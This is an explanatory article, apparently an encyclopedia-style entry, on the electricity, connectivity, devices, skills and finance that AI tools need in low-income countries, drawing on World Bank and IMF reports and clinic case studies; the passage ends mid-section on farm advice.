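# Infrastructure for AI in low-income countries: electricity, connectivity, technical support and finance

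## What an AI tool needs in order to work in a low-income setting

In low-income countries, infrastructure for AI means the electricity, phones and computers, network connections, technical support and money that people need before an AI tool is useful to them. "Low-income" is the poorest of the World Bank's four country income groups. The same shortages are common in poorer districts of middle-income countries such as Kenya and India. "Low-income setting" is a wider term for any place where people, firms or public services lack money and often lack reliable power, internet or trained staff.

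According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), fewer than half of the people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023, and about a quarter used the internet in 2024. Even people connected to the grid may still lack steady power. Following a single question through an AI tool is the easiest way to see how these gaps affect it.

### One request from start to finish

A nurse working alone in a rural clinic sees a pregnant woman with a headache and high blood pressure. The nearest doctor is hours away, and the nurse wants a second opinion on whether to send the woman to hospital. She types the question into an AI assistant, a chat program that runs on a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary language).

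A clinician needs a device to use an AI tool. In low- and middle-income countries, clinicians most often reach decision-support tools on their own phones, according to *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*. A clinic may therefore depend on one clinician's own phone, and it loses access to the tool if she breaks the phone or changes jobs. If she owns only a basic phone, she can use only a service that works by call or text message.

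A charged phone will keep working through a short power cut, but a clinic's internet router and the desktop computer that holds its patient records will probably go off at once. In *Healthcare Providers' Perceptions and Multi-Level Determinants of Adoption*, an interview study about a proposed AI tool for reading electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity), Ethiopian health workers called stable electricity and internet basic requirements, because an interruption to either could stop the tool and delay care. The tool was not yet in routine use, so they were describing what they expected.

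An AI tool also needs a reliable network. Penda Health, a private chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, added a button called AI Consult to its electronic medical records. When a clinician presses it, the system sends the patient's notes, vital signs and test results, without the name, to OpenAI's GPT-4 model and shows the reply. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians found the button easy to use except when the network dropped or the system froze. Some also disliked that it works only when the record system does. Penda's clinics have much sturdier infrastructure than most in Kenya, so a rural nurse should expect more trouble.

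If the nurse's question gets through, it goes to a data centre that may be on another continent. The data centre provides compute, the processing hardware used to train and run AI models. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and it is far less expensive than training the model. Answering her question requires inference on compute that somebody else owns. If the provider has an outage, withdraws the model or blocks the account, she gets no answer, even if everything in the clinic is working.

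A model small enough to run on the device itself needs neither a network connection nor a remote server, but it demands more of the device and its battery. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes such an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers timed it on a single high-end tablet. They have not tested it on the cheaper devices that clinics would probably use, or measured how fast it drains a battery over a ward shift. They have also not yet studied how nurses and midwives use it, and it works only in English, although people in Zanzibar speak Swahili.

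AI tools can also perform poorly in local languages. The World Bank reports that large language models scored on average about 45 percentage points lower on tests in 16 African languages with little digitised text than in English and French. Newer models may have closed part of the gap.

The model also needs local information. At Penda, AI Consult sometimes recommended medicines that are not sold in Kenya, or tests that clinics of that size do not usually run. It departed from the health ministry's protocols, such as those on fluids for dehydration, and misidentified a local brand of cough syrup as an antibiotic. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may make fewer such mistakes, but no general model can have information about a clinic's current stock unless someone provides it. The model also relies on the notes it receives about the patient, and a clinic that keeps its records on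 paper can send little beyond what the nurse has time to type.

The nurse then has to notice when the answer is wrong, and she has to think of consulting the tool at all. Clinicians at Penda often skipped it when they felt sure of a case, and Obong'o and colleagues suspect that they missed some useful advice through overconfidence. Use grew from 4 percent of visits to 47 percent over eight months in 2024, while clinicians received repeated training and encouragement from colleagues.

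When all these requirements are met, an AI tool can help clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians who rated the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Even at these well-equipped clinics, achieving this result took an active effort to get staff to use the tool. And if the correct advice is to send the pregnant woman to hospital, there must still be a hospital and a vehicle to take her there.

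Finally, someone must pay for the tool. Mobile data, model fees, repairs and salaries are costs that recur every month or year, unlike the one-off price of a phone. If nobody pays for the data bundle, the assistant stops working, just as it would in a power cut. Having the money may not be enough. The World Bank notes that firms in developing countries can struggle to obtain foreign currency, or to use a credit card, to buy AI services from foreign providers, and that small firms find it harder than large ones to get around the problem.

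### Why the conditions are worth little apart

Economists call two things complements when each raises the benefit of the other. Write V for the benefit a clinic gets. A tablet and electricity are complements if

V(tablet and electricity) − V(electricity alone) > V(tablet alone) − V(neither).

The tablet adds more where there is power than where there is none. Without power, it adds almost nothing to the clinic, because a tablet that nobody can charge is useless after the first day. Electricity also runs lights and a vaccine refrigerator, so it is worth having even if the AI tool disappoints, whereas a subscription to an AI service has no second use.

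When an AI tool depends on many things at once, small weaknesses in each add up. Suppose the nurse's request depends on seven things (device, charge, network, distant computer, language and data, judgment, a paid bill), and each is in order on 19 days out of 20, independently of the rest. All seven are in order on 0.95⁷ of days, or about 70 percent. If the network works only every other day, the figure falls to 37 percent. A perfect phone battery would then raise it only to 39 percent, while a perfect network would double it to about 74 percent. If the network never works, improving the other six achieves nothing, which is why a donor who supplies only tablets may see no result. In practice, failures are not always independent, since one power cut can take out the router and the mobile mast together. People also find ways around gaps, for instance by asking the question later from the road.

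Google Health supplied clinics in Thailand with an AI tool that examines photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes. The tool rejected more than 20 percent of the nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in the pictures it had learned from. When it rejected a photograph, nurses read the patient's written history instead and sent home those who seemed unlikely to have the condition. Slow connections also held up the queue, because uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute in the clinics. One clinic lost its internet for two hours in a single day. The World Bank, which retells the case from a 2020 study, calls this a moving bottleneck, meaning that a country can fix one shortage and then be held back by another.

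The World Bank divides the complements of AI into two kinds. Deployment complements are what any AI tool needs wherever it runs, such as electricity, connectivity, capable staff and clear rules. Customization complements fit a tool to a place, and are mainly local data and people with the technical skill to use them. The World Bank's earlier *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) had a shorter list, the "four Cs": connectivity, compute, context (data) and competency (skills). That list puts electricity under connectivity and leaves out money, though these are two of the things most likely to be missing in the nurse's clinic. An Ethiopian medical director quoted in *Policy, Financing, and Regulatory Barriers to Adopting AI-Powered Electrocardiography Interpretation* said that if AI is to reach remote areas, power and internet "must be handled in parallel".

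### Adopt, adapt and advance

How much infrastructure a country needs depends on what it wants to do with AI. The World Bank distinguishes three levels.

Adopting AI means using tools that already exist, as the nurse does when she opens a commercial chatbot. This takes electricity, a connection, a device and basic skills at the place of use, while the provider supplies the computing power. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) point out in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that a country can buy computing power from abroad. It can therefore use AI without having any computing power of its own.

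Adapting AI means fitting an existing model to local needs. A health ministry might link the assistant to its own treatment guidelines and drug list, so that the model searches them before answering. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it is fairly cheap. Developers can also train an existing model further on local text, which takes more data, more compute and engineers with rarer skills. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, started from Llama 3, an open model from the American company Meta, and still drew on nearly 200 professionals from more than 60 institutions. Adaptation would address the errors about medicines and protocols at Penda, but not the dropped connections.

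Advancing AI means building frontier models, the most capable of their time, and the infrastructure behind them. The biggest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The World Bank uses "advancing" somewhat loosely to include smaller models that developers train from scratch for local languages. Even these are expensive. The Indian company Sarvam AI got six months of government-supported access to more than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for its two large models.

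The levels differ in the kind of infrastructure they need as well as the amount. Adopting AI takes a little power and a modest connection at thousands of scattered clinics, schools and shops, while advancing it takes an enormous supply of both at a few sites. A national data centre and solar panels on clinic roofs therefore cannot substitute for each other, though politicians may present either as investment in AI. The World Bank advises governments to balance support for data centres against investment in basic power and internet access where many people still lack them. It expects the largest gains for developing countries to come from adaptation, but an adapted tool needs the same electricity and, usually, the same connection as an imported one.

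### Technology transfer and two expectations

Technology transfer is the movement of tools and know-how from the places that develop them to other places. Economists who study it have long worried about "inappropriate technology", meaning inventions that suit the conditions where they were developed but fail elsewhere. The World Bank gives the example of a tractor that is built for thousand-acre fields and relies on bank credit and a steady supply of diesel, but ends up on an African farm of less than an acre. AI makes this problem more acute because a model can be sent abroad in seconds at almost no cost, without the power supply, network and trained staff it needs. *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* describes a device that passed its laboratory tests but did less well in a field trial in rural Bangladesh and Uganda. Results like these are why discussions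 of AI transfer now turn so quickly to infrastructure.

The World Bank (2026) said when it launched its report in August that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. It also said that, without deliberate action, AI could widen the gaps between countries.

The hopeful view rests largely on how quickly AI is spreading compared with earlier technologies. The World Bank estimates that poorer countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones, electricity about 40 years after, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. In Kenya and Nigeria, the share of formal firms with at least five employees that used AI rose from less than 5 percent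 in 2022 to about 40 percent by 2025, much the same as in the United States.

The comparison makes AI's spread look a little better than it was, because it sets a delay in years for lower-income countries beside a share of web traffic for middle-income ones. Low- and middle-income countries have more than 80 percent of the world's people, so half the traffic is still less than their share of the population. ChatGPT also depended on the earlier technologies, so it could reach only people who already had a phone, a way to charge it and an internet connection. Countries skipped landline telephones and went straight to mobile phones, but the World Bank doubts that they can skip a technology with as many uses as electricity in the same way.

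History also supports the gloomier view. Each wave of such technologies reached poorer countries sooner than the last but widened the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used it. The early figures for AI fit that pattern. The World Bank reports that by April 2025 almost a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. In low-income countries fewer than 1 in 100 did (0.7 percent), and in the lower-middle-income group the share was 4.7 percent. Mahler and colleagues estimate that visits per internet user in May 2025 were nearly 50 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Use has probably grown since, and counting only ChatGPT misses people who prefer other services, above all in China. But these figures cover only internet users, so the lack of a connection cannot explain the whole difference. Mahler and colleagues also point to the price of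 data, models that handle local languages poorly, and a lack of digital skills.

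## Finding the missing condition and deciding what comes first

Anyone who wants to spend money on AI in a low-income setting has to work out what is missing there. Economists call a missing condition the binding constraint if supplying it, with everything else unchanged, would raise the benefit most. It may be power in one clinic and staff time in the next. A clinic manager can find it by taking measurements on site. A government has to rely on national statistics, surveys and economic models, which cover far more places but are easier to misread.

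### Checking a single site

The manager should ask whether AI suits the problem before measuring anything. The World Bank advises governments to start from an operational problem, and warns that adding AI to a badly designed process automates the process's inefficiencies.

If AI suits the problem, the manager can take six readings. Two weeks should be enough to catch ordinary faults, as long as they include the busiest day. A solar-powered site needs a second check in the rainy season.

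| Reading | How to take it | What a poor reading rules out | What may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of power | Note when each cut starts and ends during opening hours | Desktop computers, routers and other equipment without a battery | Phones and tablets that staff can charge at other times |
| Voltage | Leave a plug-in meter running and read it morning, noon and evening | Sensitive equipment, such as an X-ray machine, unless it has a stabiliser | Most phone and laptop chargers, which accept roughly 100 to 240 volts |
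| Speed at busy times | Test uploads, downloads and failed requests at the busiest hour | Tools that send photographs, sound or video | Text tools, and tools that run on the device |
| Working devices | Switch on every device, install the tool and run it on battery for an hour | Apps that need more memory or newer software | Services that use calls or text messages |
| Staff time | Time real consultations with and without the tool | Tools that need typing at every visit | Tools that staff use only for difficult cases |
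| Unpaid bills | Read a year of bills for power, data and repairs | Anything with a monthly fee, until someone agrees to pay it | Free tools on a connection that someone already pays for |

The connection speed a clinic needs depends on the tool. At an upload speed of 0.5 megabits per second, a typed question of 4 kilobytes uploads in well under a second, while a 5-megabyte photograph takes 80 seconds. A clinic that photographs each of its 60 patients a day once would spend 80 minutes a day waiting for uploads, so this connection is too slow for the photograph tool but fast enough for the text tool.

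Staff time is easy to forget because no instrument measures it. A nurse who sees 40 patients in six hours has nine minutes for each. If typing notes into an AI assistant takes three of those minutes, she cannot use it for every patient, but she might use it for the two or three hardest cases.

Checking the bills helps to interpret the other readings. What looks like a network fault can be a connection that is dead because the clinic has not paid for data since March. In that case, a faster connection might make matters worse, because it would probably cost more each month.

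Electricity, connectivity, affordable data and adequate devices deserve attention before anyone compares AI models. The World Bank notes that these can matter more for keeping a tool in use than how sophisticated its technology is.

The six readings show what is weak, but not which weakness prevents the most use. To find out, staff can log every occasion when the tool might have helped and what, if anything, stopped them from using it. For example, a clinic might log 100 such occasions. The router has no power on 30 of them, the network is down on 14 of the remaining 70, and the nurse has no time on 28 of the remaining 56, which leaves 28 uses. Lack of power is the most common obstacle in the log, so a donor might well decide to buy a battery.

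With constant power, however, the network would still fail on 20 of the 100 occasions, and the nurse would lack time on half of the other 80. The battery would therefore raise the number of uses from 28 to 40. A perfect network would raise it only to 35, while giving the nurse enough time would raise it to 56. Staff time is the binding constraint, even though power caused more of the recorded failures. Power looks more important in the log than it is because staff record only the first obstacle they meet, and they need power before anything else.

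This calculation assumes that the faults are independent, and it leaves out price. A battery that adds 12 uses may be better value than a second nurse who adds 28, because the clinic has to pay the nurse every month. Whichever the manager chooses, he or she needs to start a new log afterwards, because a different constraint may then limit use.

### Checking a country

A ministry can follow the same chain of conditions in national statistics and look for the steepest drop, but it should compare the figures because any one alone can mislead. The World Bank reports that 63 percent of adults in low-income countries own a mobile phone, a larger share than have electricity. Many owners evidently charge their phones away from home, so a phone-based tool is not ruled out where homes lack electricity. A service that works by call or text message could also reach perhaps twice as many people as one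 that needs the internet, which only about a quarter use. The ministry also needs these figures by district, since a national average combines the capital with villages that have neither power nor signal.

A readiness index is a quicker but cruder guide. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages scores for four pillars: digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks. Sub-Saharan Africa scores lower than any other region. Africa's average is about 0.35, against 0.48 for the world, though Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, the Seychelles and South Africa are well ahead of their neighbours. The paper recommends using the index as a diagnostic rather than a ranking.

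A minister can use the index to identify a weak pillar. The overall score is less useful, because averaging lets a strength in one pillar offset a weakness in another. A country that scores 0.1 on digital infrastructure and 0.6 on the other three pillars has the same average, 0.475, as a country that scores 0.475 on all four. But good laws cannot make up for a clinic's lack of a connection. The index also has no pillar for electricity, and its scores are national, so they cannot help a ministry choose between districts. Schindler and colleagues write that the index also shows where investment would bring the highest returns. That seems too strong, because a return compares a benefit with a cost and the index measures neither.

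Public agencies within one country differ as well. The World Bank suggests that an agency whose records are still partly on paper should begin with existing AI tools and at most run small pilots of adapted ones. Once the agency has working administrative systems and some capacity for oversight, adapting models to its own data becomes the priority. Building complex models from scratch rarely makes sense. Governments are often tempted to skip the earlier steps because a national language model attracts more political attention than tidier records. Singapore's SEA-LION project set out to train language models for Southeast Asia from scratch, but switched to customising existing ones when better open models became available.

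### The IMF's estimate of the gains

Schindler and colleagues also estimate how much AI could raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa over ten years. They follow a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu applied to the United States. For each sector of the economy they multiply four numbers, and then they add up the sectors:

productivity gain = sum over sectors of (output weight × exposure × adoption × task-level gain)

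The output weight is the sector's gross output divided by GDP, which is the value of everything the economy produces in a year minus what firms buy from one another. Exposure is the share of the sector's tasks that AI can affect. Adoption is the share of workers or firms that use AI. The task-level gain is the share of a task's cost that using AI saves.

In a simple example, the whole economy is one sector with a weight of 1, an exposure of 0.2 and a task-level gain of 0.3. If adoption is 0.1, productivity rises by 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent. If adoption is 0.3, productivity rises by 1.8 percent. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, tripling any one of them triples the result, and if any one is zero, the result is zero.

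The IMF's model uses low inputs for sub-Saharan Africa. Only about 22 percent of jobs have much exposure to AI, largely because so many people farm or do other manual work. Adoption is below 10 percent, as measured by AI activity on Windows computers. Microsoft adjusts that measure for people who use phones instead, but it is still not well suited to a region that relies on mobile networks. The model also assumes that AI saves only about a third as much in agriculture as in manufacturing, construction or services. With these inputs, Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI would raise productivity by 0.2 percent over the decade, compared with about 1 percent in Europe.

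To get from productivity to GDP, they assume firms invest more as their productivity rises. They divide the productivity gain by one minus the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Their results imply a share of about half, so the 0.2 percent productivity gain becomes 0.4 percent of GDP.

The best case changes three assumptions:

| Step | Addition to productivity over ten years (percentage points) |
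|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 |
| AI spreads to more sectors | 0.3 |
| Faster adoption | 0.8 |
| Larger gains in agriculture | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.1 |

With the extra investment, GDP rises by about 4 percent over the decade, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. The adoption step assumes that adoption in sub-Saharan Africa rises from less than 10 percent today to about 40 percent. Because the formula multiplies its terms, the gain credited to each step also depends on the order of the steps, so the 0.8 for adoption is not fixed.

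Schindler and colleagues describe the low end of the range as a snapshot of what today's barriers permit and the high end as dependent on policy, so neither is a forecast. The method is also very sensitive to its inputs. Acemoglu put the gain in American productivity at about 0.7 percent over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel used the same approach with more optimistic assumptions and got up to 6 percent.

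The model also leaves out knock-on effects between sectors. When AI raises productivity in some sectors, the slower ones can weigh more heavily on the average. In a separate analysis, one member of the IMF team found that this lowers the gains by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The paper calls the effect small, but over ten years it adds up to about one percentage point, half of the best-case gain. The separate analysis also includes links between sectors that raise the gains, so this loss cannot simply be subtracted from the best-case figure.

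For infrastructure planners, the formula's biggest limitation is that it has no term for electricity or internet access. These affect the result mainly through adoption, a number the economists choose. In the simple example, raising adoption from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 1.2 percent to productivity, or about $120 million a year by the end of the decade in a $10 billion economy. This gives a finance minister a rough idea of how much is at stake. To work out the return on a power line, the minister would also need to know how many more people would use AI because of it, what the line would cost, and what it would be worth to people who never use AI.

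### What firms and governments report

Asking people what stops them is more direct. In 2026 the World Bank published a survey of 3,813 formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. Firms that did not use AI most often cited lack of knowledge and high cost. Lack of knowledge also kept some firms that already used AI from using it more.

The survey does not show whether firms still have much trouble with power and connections, because neither electricity nor internet access is among the seven answers in the World Bank's chart. Those answers are lack of knowledge, cost, worries about privacy or security, lack of skilled workers, laws and regulations, lack of data, and disappointment with earlier use. Each firm could choose only one, and a firm that would have to run a generator to use AI might well have chosen cost.

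The sample is also limited to registered firms with at least five employees in manufacturing, construction and services, which leaves out farms and informal businesses. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of people work in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. None of the six countries is in the low-income group.

Many of the firms that did take part have probably already paid to get around bad infrastructure. Schindler and colleagues report that 78 percent of firms in sub-Saharan Africa have routine power cuts, and that 86 percent of Nigerian firms own or share a generator. A tailor with one sewing machine may have no backup power.

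India may offer better evidence. The World Bank asked the AI questions there in March and April 2026, in a short follow-up to its regular Enterprise Survey, which covers infrastructure separately. The World Bank (2026) has made the Indian questionnaire and data available. If researchers can match firms' answers across the two surveys, they could check whether firms with more power cuts use AI less, whatever reason those firms give.

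The World Bank surveyed 57 governments, 24 of them in low-income or lower-middle-income economies. For AI in services that deal directly with the public, such as clinics and schools, officials stressed the limited skills of citizens and staff, poor connectivity, and AI that works badly in local languages. More than 75 percent of governments in the poorer group called language an important barrier. For AI inside government offices, officials most often cited the quality and availability of data.

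A tax authority in the capital usually has power and an internet connection, and a few specialists can run its AI system. Its next problem is that its records are incomplete or on paper. A village clinic may still lack power, an internet connection or people who can run the system.

The format of the World Bank's questions may also explain why governments mentioned connectivity and firms did not. Officials rated every barrier on a list that included connectivity, while firms chose one answer from a list that apparently did not. Electricity is also missing from the charted answers in both parts of the government survey. The respondents were officials, not the nurses and teachers who have to cope with power cuts.

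To find the binding constraint on AI use, a survey would need to list power and internet among the possible answers, let people choose more than one, and cover informal businesses. Even then, it would record only what people believe is stopping them. A shopkeeper who has never tried an AI tool may not know that their connection is too slow for it.

### Which investment should come first?

Most people agree that a country eventually needs power, useful tools and people who can use them well, but they disagree about what to fund next.

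Those who favour putting basic infrastructure first can point to rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa. According to the World Bank, 32 percent of them had no regular electricity and 68 percent had no consistent internet access as of 2024. Better software will not fix either problem. Power lines and cables take years to build, so a government that waits for proof that AI is useful before building them will not have them when that proof arrives. Electricity will also still have other uses if AI disappoints. Schindler and colleagues argue that in many countries the binding constraint is the high cost and poor reliability of infrastructure, not a lack of AI tools.

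This approach would mean a long wait. About 670 million people worldwide have no electricity, and 85 percent of them, about 570 million, live in sub-Saharan Africa. Some 35 million people there gain access each year, but because the population is growing, the number without electricity falls by only 5 million. At this pace, reaching everyone in the region would take more than a century.

People who want to supply usable tools now can reply that many of their users already have a phone and a signal. Across the six developing countries in the World Bank survey, about a fifth of formal firms with 5 to 19 workers use AI chatbots, not far behind a quarter in the United States. Some tools need very little infrastructure. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones and weak networks and costs about $5 per student. If such tools wait for a slow electrification programme,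 children who are ten today will have left school before it reaches their village. Early projects also let officials practise running AI services and learn what people will use.

But tools that rely on existing phones leave out the 37 percent of adults in low-income countries who do not own one, and these adults are likely to be among the poorest. Small projects also often stay small. Schindler and colleagues warn of a "valley of death" in which promising pilots never get the funding to expand.

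The best evidence for putting skills and management first comes from Kenya, where researchers offered small business owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while those doing badly did worse with the assistant than without it. All the owners could use WhatsApp, so a lack of phones or internet can hardly explain the difference. The World Bank attributes it to the stronger owners' ability to choose good advice and apply it. Newer models may give better advice, but owners still have to decide which suggestions to follow. If the result holds elsewhere, extending a tool to more villages without support could harm the businesses that most need help.

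Some of these skills are quick to teach. In a three-month programme for young businesses, workshops on how AI-based companies organise their work raised the number of uses firms found for AI by 44 percent, though those firms presumably already had power and internet. Basic skills take much longer. Teaching a generation to read takes at least as long as building a grid, and in sub-Saharan Africa 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. The World Bank expects AI training to achieve little for adults who never learned the basics.

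The World Bank's own answer is a policy matrix, which sorts measures by area and by whether a country aims to adopt, adapt or advance AI. A shortened version looks like this:

| Area | Adopt | Adapt | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Low-cost electricity, broadband, affordable devices | Grid modernisation, faster networks | Large-scale clean power |
| Data | Digital public records | Shared data, including in local languages | Data for frontier research |
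| Compute | Not applicable | Cloud vouchers, shared computing | Domestic data centres |
| Business environment | Simpler licensing, access to foreign currency, help in finding suppliers | Same | Same |
| Innovation | Not applicable | Research grants, business incubators | International research partnerships |
| Basic skills | Better teaching in schools, early childhood programmes | Regular curriculum updates | Same as for adapting |
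| Advanced skills | Not applicable | Reform of vocational and higher education | Frontier research programmes |

The matrix is most useful for showing what can wait. Compute, innovation and advanced skills have no entry under "adopt", so a country that mainly wants to use existing tools can leave them until later. The World Bank says that in the short to medium term, most low-income and lower-middle-income countries should put most of their effort into infrastructure, the business environment and skills for adoption.

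The World Bank's table is less useful for deciding what should come first. Its "adopt" column lists electricity, basic skills and support for firms without giving their costs or ranking them. The column includes little about supplying tools now, mainly services that introduce firms to AI suppliers. The World Bank accepts that no country can do everything at once and advises governments to concentrate on the most limiting constraints, but they still have to identify which those are.

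The World Bank also warns that investment in one area brings smaller returns, sometimes much smaller, when a government neglects the others. This is because the areas are complements. If 30 percent of people in a district have the infrastructure for an AI tool, 40 percent have the skills, and the two are independent, then 12 percent can use it well. Extending the infrastructure to another 10 percent of people raises that to 16 percent. If only 10 percent of people had the skills, the same investment would raise the figure from 3 percent to 4 percent, which is a quarter of the benefit.

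This is a reason not to put everything into power lines, or apps, or training, but it does not mean that each should get an equal share. In the district where 40 percent have the skills, ten more points of infrastructure add four points of use, while ten more points of skills add only three, so infrastructure should come first if the two cost the same. Real costs will differ. The World Bank illustrates its warning with examples, such as AI lessons in schools without electricity, but does not measure how quickly the returns fall.

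The sensible order therefore varies within a country. Where people have power and a good signal but hardly use AI, training and help in choosing tools will probably help most. Where the power fails every day but most people own phones, a text or voice service can start while engineers work on the electricity supply. Where there is neither power nor signal, infrastructure has to come first, and the government should base the case for it on the ordinary benefits of electricity and communication, because the gains from AI are too uncertain to justify the cost.

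When a project starts is a separate question from how much money it gets. Schindler and colleagues recommend starting quick projects with measurable goals immediately, and beginning the slower infrastructure work at the same time. A text-message service costs far less than a power line, so a government could spend most of its money on infrastructure from the first year even if nearly all early users came through the text-message service.

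## Choosing a tool that works with the power, network and phones people already have

A text-message service that starts before the power line arrives is an example of what the World Bank calls small AI, meaning tools built for places where power and connections are scarce. The term covers three different kinds of tool. One is a small language model that answers questions on a phone without an internet connection. Another is a model that does a single job, such as recognising disease on a leaf. The third is a large model in a distant data centre that people reach by phone call or text message, so only the demands on the user are small.

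### Six ways to deliver an answer

The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how much they demand at the place of use.

| Method | Equipment | Data for each use | In an outage | Literacy | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice worked out centrally and sent by text | Basic phone | No internet data | The message arrives when the signal returns | Reading | Detail, and often the chance to ask a question |
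| Voice call | Basic phone | Airtime only | The call drops | None | A written record |
| Messaging app | Usually a smartphone | A few kilobytes for text, often 100 or more for a photograph or voice note | Messages wait for a signal | Little, if the app takes voice notes | Privacy |
| On-device model | Smartphone or tablet with enough memory | None after the first download | Works until the battery runs out | Depends on the app | Quality and updates |
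| Local server | A server, and any device on the building's Wi-Fi | No internet data | Works without internet, stops without power | Depends on the app | Simplicity, because someone must maintain the server |
| Cloud application | Smartphone or computer with a steady connection | Kilobytes to many megabytes | Stops | Usually reading and typing | Privacy, and any use offline |

A text message holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet but only 70 in scripts such as Hindi's or Amharic's, which is still enough for a planting date. The sender can correct the advice for everyone with a single change, and can use as much computing to produce it as its budget allows. But the phone company and anyone who shares the phone can read the messages, so they are a poor way to send an HIV result.

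Voice calls reach people who cannot read. With Ask Viamo Anything, a caller dials a local number on a basic phone, asks a question aloud and hears a spoken answer from a large language model in the cloud. The World Bank reports that in Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, new callers typically ask one question about one or two topics, while people who have called five to ten times have about five exchanges on three to five topics. The World Bank interprets this as a sign of trust, but people who disliked the service presumably stopped calling, which could also explain the difference. Voice services also need software to turn the caller's speech into text, and it does this badly in languages with few recordings to learn from.

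The chip company NVIDIA describes UlangiziAI, a WhatsApp chatbot that gives farmers in Malawi advice in English or Chichewa. About 30 percent of Malawians cannot read or write, so the chatbot accepts voice notes. Few farmers have a smartphone, so Opportunity International, the charity behind the chatbot, trains local agents and gives each of them a phone to ask it questions for farmers. Farmers without a smartphone can use UlangiziAI only when an agent is around.

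An on-device model keeps working when the network fails, and users' questions can stay on the phone. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, works this way, and the World Bank says it has proved more accurate than agricultural extension officers (advisers who visit farms). The main drawback is that each phone has to download updates itself, so one that has been offline for a year may still recommend a pesticide that the government has since banned.

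A local server can run a bigger model than a phone can and share it with a whole hospital or school, without sending patients' records off site. But the server needs power all day, and if it fails, nobody can use the tool. Cloud applications give access to the best models and the quickest updates, but they need power, a working device and a network connection, as Penda's clinicians found when their network dropped.

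Projects can combine these methods. *Mind the gap*, an article from the international agricultural research network CGIAR, describes iShamba, a Kenyan service that reaches more than 550,000 farmers by text, voice and WhatsApp. The service still leaves many women underserved.

### Making a model fit on a phone

A language model stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. The memory it needs is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes.

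| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 3.8 billion | 7.6 GB | 3.8 GB | 1.9 GB |
| 10 billion | 20 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 100 GB | 50 GB |

Developers can therefore shrink a model by using fewer parameters or by rounding each one so that it takes fewer bits to store, which is called quantisation. Going from 16 bits to 8 usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but going to 4 or below can reduce it more. The World Bank suggests that models of up to 10 billion parameters can run on a phone or laptop and that those of 10 to 100 billion need a single server. Its memory figures match those in the 16-bit column, so quantisation should let somewhat larger models run on each kind of machine.

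Models with fewer parameters are normally less capable. Developers recover some of the loss through distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a large "teacher". The student can also train on answers about one region or subject. It tends to pick up the teacher's mistakes too, so if the teacher is weak in Hausa, the student probably will be as well.

These methods have improved quickly. According to the World Bank, the smallest model that was about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. At 4 bits each, 3.8 billion parameters take up 1.9 gigabytes. That fits easily on an expensive phone, but on a cheap one with 4 gigabytes of memory, it leaves little for the operating system and other apps.

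Speed can be a bigger problem than memory. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each token the phone has to read nearly all the parameters from memory. The fastest it can write is therefore

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the model

A good phone that reads 40 gigabytes a second could write about 21 tokens a second with the 1.9-gigabyte model, so a 200-token answer would take about 10 seconds. A cheap phone that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take 38 seconds.

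The wait is longer in some languages. The World Bank notes that models trained on languages in the Latin script tend to split text in other scripts into many more tokens, which can also destroy some of the meaning. If an answer in Amharic takes three times as many tokens as the same answer in English, the cheap phone needs almost two minutes to write it.

Slower answers also use more battery. Suppose the cheap phone draws 5 watts while generating an answer and its battery stores 15 watt-hours. Sixty English answers a day would use about 21 percent of a full charge, and sixty Amharic answers about 63 percent. Real phones will differ, partly because they slow down as they heat up. A project should therefore time the tool on the cheapest phone its users own, in their own language.

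Models that do a single job avoid much of this trouble. Nuru only has to choose a label for a leaf, so its model can be tiny, and testers can check it against photographs that experts have already labelled. A narrow model can even beat a general one. The World Bank cites a small model, trained for the task, that flagged hate speech on Nigerian Twitter better than a far larger one.

### Farm advice by text message and phone call

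The case for giving farmers automated advice is strong because they have so few human advisers. In Nigeria, one public extension agent may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers.

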